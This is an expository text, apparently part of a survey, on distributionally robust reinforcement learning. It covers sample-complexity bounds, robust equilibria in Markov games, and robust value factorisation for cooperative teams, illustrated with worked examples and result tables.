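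Imagine a delivery robot that receives a reward of 1 for each step on the road and never leaves the road in training. Beside the road is a ditch, where the reward is 0 and there are two levers. One lever returns the robot to the road and the other does nothing, but the robot's training data cannot show which is which. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the worst-case environment can move the robot into the ditch with probability 0.1 at every step. At γ = 0.9, a policy that always pulls the right lever has a robust value of 9.1 on the road, while one that always pulls the wrong lever has 5.3. If the policy can use only the current state, the safest plan is to choose between the levers with equal probability, which gives a value of 8.5. This is 0.6 below the value of pulling the right lever, and more training does not reduce the gap. With a simulator, a few samples from the ditch would be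 enough to identify the right lever.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about this difficulty in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. For episodes of T steps and a total variation set, there are processes in which every learning algorithm loses an amount of order ρT per episode on average, no matter how many episodes it plays. They trace the problem to support shift: the worst case includes states that the training environment never reaches. KL and χ² balls cannot add such states, but they can make very rare states common, so a learner may still have to wait a long time to see them in training.

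The assumption that removes the obstacle is surprisingly simple. Lu and colleagues require the lowest robust value of any state to be zero. A state that pays nothing and that the learner can never leave is enough. Suppose the robot can also break down for good. Nature now has something worse to do with its probability of 0.1 than to push the robot into the ditch, and the robust value on the road is

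$$\frac{1}{1-0.9\times0.9}\approx5.3,$$

whichever lever the policy would have pulled. The learner knows that the shifted probability is worth zero, so it can work out the worst case from the transitions it has seen. It never has to visit the breakdown state.

Under this assumption, their algorithm learns a policy within ε of the best robust one in a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{SA\,T^2\min\{T,\,1/\rho\}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

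The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated robust values of actions it has seldom tried, because a learner that can still collect data should explore them. Shi and Chi instead subtract a penalty, because a learner limited to fixed records should avoid actions it knows little about.

With T in place of 1/(1 − γ), the bound has the same form as the one for a simulator, so learning by acting in the environment takes no more samples, in order of magnitude, than learning from a simulator. The assumption holds for a robot that can destroy itself, but not for a warehouse that recovers from every bad week, because the lowest value there is well above zero. In the warehouse, the learner would need some other way to find out about states it has never visited.

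## Several learners in an uncertain environment

When several learners share an environment, each one's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others may be guarding against different risks. An equilibrium must therefore account for how cautious learners respond to one another.

### Two cautious firms

Suppose two firms sell the same product at no cost. If they produce x₁ and x₂, the price is z − x₁ − x₂, where z is the level of demand. Neither firm knows the distribution of z. Each has samples from its own market survey, with empirical distribution $\hat p_i$, and puts a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ_i around them. The firms are in a distributionally robust Nash equilibrium if each output solves

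$$\max_{x_i}\;\min_{q\,\in\,\mathcal U_{\rho_i}(\hat p_i)}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\left[x_i\,(z-x_1-x_2)\right],$$

given the other firm's output. The worst case lowers average demand by ρ_i, so firm i's best reply to an output x_j is half of its survey average minus ρ_i minus x_j. In the table, both surveys average 12, which is also the true average.

| Radius of firm 1 | Radius of firm 2 | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | True profit of firm 1 | True profit of firm 2 |
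|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 18 |

If only one firm is cautious, it loses market share to its rival. If both are cautious, they earn more than two plug-in firms would, because their total output is 6, which is what a cartel would choose. Caution can therefore help players in a game for reasons unrelated to sampling error.

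Each firm's guarantee now depends on the other's behaviour. In the last row, a firm's robust value is 9, but if its rival produced 5 instead of 3, the firm's worst case would fall to 3. The firms can reach the equilibrium without seeing each other's surveys. If each keeps adjusting to the other's last output, the distance from the equilibrium halves every round.

### Robust Markov games

A Markov game is a decision process with several players, who choose their actions simultaneously. The next state depends on the joint action a, and player i receives a reward r_i(s, a) between 0 and 1 at each of H steps. In Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, each player puts a total variation ball of its own radius ρ_i around the nominal next-state distribution of every joint action. It then evaluates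 a joint policy π by its own worst case:

$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h(s)}\left[r_{i,h}(s,a)+\min_{q\,\in\,\mathcal U_i(h,s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

In a robust Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently and no player can raise its robust value by changing its policy alone. In a robust coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), a mediator draws a joint action at random and privately recommends to each player its part, and no player can raise its robust value by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. Every robust Nash equilibrium is also a robust CCE. Most learning results are for CCEs because a CCE only has to satisfy linear inequalities, whereas nobody knows a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria, even with two players and a known model.

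Each player has its own worst case, so a zero-sum game usually stops being zero-sum. For example, if a fair coin decides which of two players wins 1 from the other, and both use a radius of 0.1, each has a robust value of −0.2, so the values sum to −0.4.

Players with identical interests can disagree too. Suppose two partners always receive the same reward and must choose between a guaranteed 0.75 and a project that pays 1 with an estimated probability of 0.9. A partner with a radius of 0.1 values the project at 0.8 and prefers it, while a partner with a radius of 0.2 values it at 0.7 and prefers the guaranteed reward.

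Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues motivate robust equilibria with a game between a fisherman and the authorities, who punish illegal fishing. They compare two cities whose environments differ only slightly (a parameter is 0.049 in one and 0.051 in the other). The ordinary equilibrium leads to no punishments in one city and to the fisherman losing his licence in the other, while the robust equilibrium is the same in both. But robustness generally moves such a tipping point instead of removing it. In the Left–Right game with a radius of 0.15, the robust choice changes when the observed frequency of Left passes 0.75, and near that frequency it is as sensitive to small changes as the plug-in choice is near 0.6.

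### Why the number of joint actions matters

To learn a robust equilibrium from a simulator, Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues draw the same number of next states for every step, state and joint action. Working backwards from the last step, they compute every player's worst-case value for each joint action and then an equilibrium of the resulting one-step game. With D as the smaller of H and 1/min ρ_i, the total number of samples needed is of order

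$$\frac{SH^3D\prod_i A_i}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where A_i is the number of actions of player i. No player can then gain more than ε by deviating. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, so a game with ten states and ten steps has ten million next-state distributions to estimate. The lower bound in the same paper contains only the largest single action set. In this example, it is 10,000 times smaller than the upper bound.

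In ordinary Markov games, the number of samples does not have to grow with the product of the players' action counts. The players can learn a CCE by playing against each other in the simulator, with each player shifting towards actions that have done well. A player only has to know how each of its own ten actions performs on average against the other players, and one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of that average.

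When the other players randomize, an estimate of a worst-case value based on one sampled next state can be wrong on average. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) shows this with a small example. One next state is worth 0, another is worth 1, and the radius is 0.5, so nature can move up to 0.5 of the probability from the good state to the bad one. The other players are equally likely to choose either of two actions, one of which always leads to the bad state and the other to the good state. The worst-case values for these actions are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. But if we average the two next-state distributions before taking the worst case, nature can move all of the good state's probability to the bad state, and the value is 0. An estimate based on one next state that is right on average for each action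 must also average 0.25 for the mixture, even though the mixture's worst-case value is 0.

### Averaging over the other players

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, change the game so that 0 is the correct answer. They put player i's ball around the next-state distribution averaged over the other players' actions,

$$\bar P_i(\cdot\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a_{-i}\mid s,a_i)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

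where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone except i. The set now depends on the other players' strategies, and each player has only S × A_i distributions to consider at each step. For the same radius, this version is at least as cautious as the standard one. In the standard game, nature cannot do any harm with its 0.5 after the action that already leads to the bad state. With an averaged distribution, it can use that unspent budget against the other action.

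Their algorithm also works backwards through the steps. At each step, the players adjust their strategies over many rounds, and every round draws a batch of next states for each player's own actions while the others follow their current strategies. The number of samples is of order

$$\frac{SH^6D\sum_i A_i}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

For five players with ten actions each, the sum is 50 instead of a product of 100,000. However, halving ε now multiplies the number of samples by 16 instead of 4, because the number of rounds and the batch size both grow like 1/ε².

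The paper also uses a different definition of a CCE, which appears to contain a slip. The mediator draws a strategy for every player, and the printed condition compares the average robust value with the average value of the best reply to each draw. This would let a player choose its reply after learning the strategies drawn for the others. Every draw would then have to be a Nash equilibrium, and Shi, Gai and colleagues note that learning a Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many samples in general. The guarantee makes sense if the player must commit to a deviation before the draw, which is how they explain the condition in words.

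### Keeping the standard game

Wang keeps the balls around individual joint actions and still avoids the product. For each step and state, starting from the end of the game, the algorithm does the following:

1. Each player draws an action from its current mixed strategy.
2. The simulator returns n next states for this one joint action.
3. Each player computes a worst-case value from the batch, using its own radius and its own estimates of what the next states are worth.
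4. Each player changes the weight of the action it took according to the result.
5. After many rounds, the mediator's distribution is the average of the joint strategies played in all rounds.

The value in step 3 is biased, but by at most the range of the next states' values divided by 2√n, however many states or players there are. The players can therefore share one batch, and the algorithm never has to estimate the distributions of joint actions that nobody plays. With A\* as the largest single action set, the number of samples is of order

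$$\frac{SA_*H^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

The fourth power of ε again comes from multiplying the number of rounds by the batch size. When the radius is zero, a batch of one is enough, so the power falls to two. It is an open question whether the power can also be two for positive radii.

Wang's method needs fewer samples than estimating every joint action separately only when there are many players. Suppose there are ten states, ten steps and ten actions per player, with a radius of 0.1, 95% confidence and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible total reward. With five players, Wang's settings require about 270 trillion samples. Estimating every joint action separately requires about 470 billion, by a simple argument that applies the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality at every step. Wang's method needs fewer samples with eight or more players, or with ten or more if ε is 0.1.

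Wang's survey of the field lists another way out, by Jiao and Li (2024), who replace the total variation ball with a contamination set like the one behind the restricted Nash response, with a weight of θ on nature's free choice. The worst case is then

$$(1-\theta)\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')+\theta\min_{s'}v(s'),$$

which is linear in p, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate and the power of ε stays at two. But this set offers a very limited kind of robustness. The last term is the same whatever the players do, so they can simply play an ordinary game in which each further step counts 1 − θ times as much. They become less patient, but they have no additional reason to avoid risky transitions.

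| Result | Centre and type of set | Samples | Factor for 5 players with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues | Each joint action, total variation | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 |
| Jiao and Li | Each joint action, contamination | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$, with θ in place of ρ in D | 50 |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Average over the others' actions, total variation | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 50 |
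| Wang | Each joint action, total variation | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | 10 |

### Errors in the model and changes in the other players

A separate uncertainty ball for each joint action protects each player against wrong transition probabilities, but not against other players deviating from the equilibrium, because the robust value averages over the equilibrium strategies.

The averaged sets of Shi, Gai and colleagues also cover some changes in the others' behaviour. If another player abandons its strategy in 5% of its visits to a state, the distribution of the next state moves by at most 0.05 in total variation, so a radius of 0.05 covers the change. The same radius must also cover errors in the transition probabilities. The sets protect only against what happens from the next state on, because the Bellman equation averages the immediate reward over the original strategies. They therefore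 give no protection in a one-step game such as the Left–Right game.

The sample bounds in the table all assume that the samples are next states from a simulator and that the algorithm sets every player's strategy. None of them covers a learner with only a limited sample of the other players' actions, such as a poker player with a record of an opponent's hands. The averaged set could be useful in that case. If the opponents' strategies never change, a learner that records its own actions and the states that follow is sampling from the averaged distribution, even if it never sees the opponents' actions. With a similar margin for the rewards, it could treat the whole game as a single-agent robust decision process.

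### Learning by playing

Without a simulator, the players have to reach informative states themselves. As in the single-agent case, they cannot learn about states that never occur in the training environment. An early method by Ma and colleagues (2023) has a bound that depends only on the largest action set, but it requires very small ambiguity sets. One version limits the radius to p_min/H, where p_min is a lower bound on the probability of visiting any state and H is the number of steps. With p_min = 0.01 and H = 10, the radius can be at most 0.001, which gives hardly any protection.

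Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, compare the more recent bounds. For total variation sets, the sample bound of Farhat and colleagues (2026) is of the same order as the one Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues obtain with a simulator, and it includes the product of the action counts. Their KL bound also has a factor of $e^{2H^2}$, which is about 10⁸⁷ when H is ten steps. Zheng and Lin (2026) assume that the game is linear in d known features. Their bound for total variation sets is of order $H^3d^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$, within a factor of about H of the lower bound.

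Ghosh and colleagues allow more general formulas for the value functions, such as neural networks. Before each episode, their algorithm uses past data to estimate every player's robust value for every deterministic joint policy, and subtracts a penalty if the estimates fit the data badly. It then treats whole policies as the moves of a one-shot game, computes an equilibrium and plays it for one episode. Over K episodes, the sum of the players' largest possible gains from deviating grows like √K, apart from the error in approximating the worst case. Halving the average gain per episode thus takes about four times as many episodes.

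The bound replaces the number of states and joint actions with a coefficient that measures how well a small error on past data guarantees a small error in predicted values. This helps only if the game has a structure that the formulas can use. If they store one value for each state and joint action, the bound contains the square of the number of joint actions, which is ten billion for five players with ten actions each. The bound also contains the logarithm of the number of policies, and this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states if all deterministic policies are allowed. Computation is a more immediate obstacle, because even a game with two players, two actions each, three states and three steps has 262,144 deterministic joint policies to evaluate before every episode.

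Roch and Wang (2026) study robust equilibria for the long-run average reward in games that never end. The reduction from the previous section also applies to several players. With total variation balls of radius ρ, a robust equilibrium for discounted rewards with accuracy ε′ is an equilibrium for average reward with accuracy (1 − γ)(ε′ + 1/ρ). For γ = 0.999, ε′ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, no player can gain more than 0.011 per step by switching to another fixed policy.

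### Teams that share one reward

Agents in a cooperative team receive a common reward, but each may have to act on only its own observations. A common solution is to train the team centrally and split the value of a joint action into a share for each agent. If the split is right, the team takes its best joint action when every agent picks the action that maximizes its own share.

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) show in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* that this can fail if each agent considers its own worst case. In their example, two agents have two actions each, and the environment follows one of two models.

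| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Team value, model 1 | Team value, model 2 | Robust team value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 and 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Agent 1's share is 0 or 0.2 for action 1 and 0.3 or 0.1 for action 2, depending on the model. Its worst cases are 0 and 0.1, so it picks action 2. By the same reasoning, agent 2 picks action 1. Together they get a robust value of 0.6, although 0.7 was available. Each agent judged one action by model 1 and the other by model 2.

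Qu and colleagues' remedy is for all agents to use the same model, the one that is worst for the team's best joint action. Their theorem assumes that nature can choose separately for every joint action, so that one model can be the worst for all of them at once. The remedy fails in the example, which does not meet this condition. Both models give the team's best joint actions a value of 0.7, so either could be the shared model. Model 1 again leads the agents to actions 2 and 1, and model 2 leads them to actions 1 and 2, which have a robust value of only 0.4.

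The experiments used a simulator in which several agents control a building's heating and cooling. Qu and colleagues trained teams in one climate and season and tested them in a different climate and season, with five training runs per method. They compared three ways of relating the agents' shares to the team value. VDN adds the shares, QMIX combines them with a function that increases with each share, and QTRAN learns the team value separately and ties the shares to it. GroupDR is an earlier robust method that trains on several environments. The table gives normalised rewards with standard errors.

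| Training method | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 0.440 ± 0.040 | 0.478 ± 0.052 | 0.654 ± 0.066 |
| GroupDR | 0.624 ± 0.056 | 0.383 ± 0.053 | 0.520 ± 0.049 |
| Robust, total variation | 0.627 ± 0.049 | 0.520 ± 0.048 | 0.733 ± 0.026 |
| Robust, contamination | 0.551 ± 0.039 | 0.500 ± 0.075 | 0.682 ± 0.026 |

The total variation version had the highest average in every column, but only its gain over non-robust VDN is clearly larger than the noise, and GroupDR did equally well with VDN. How the value was split mattered at least as much as robustness, since non-robust QTRAN beat both robust versions of VDN and QMIX. When only the season changed, the gains from total variation sets were smaller, between 0.021 and 0.045.

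Qu and colleagues chose the radius by testing on two other climates, so the robust teams benefited from some outside information about the shift. As with Jiao and Li's sets, using contamination sets only lowers the discount factor, from γ to γ(1 − ρ), so any gain over the non-robust team comes from planning less far ahead. The same applies to Qu and colleagues' tests in the video game StarCraft II, where they used only contamination sets and added noise to the agents' observations of enemy positions. Small values of ρ raised the share of games won, and large values lowered it.
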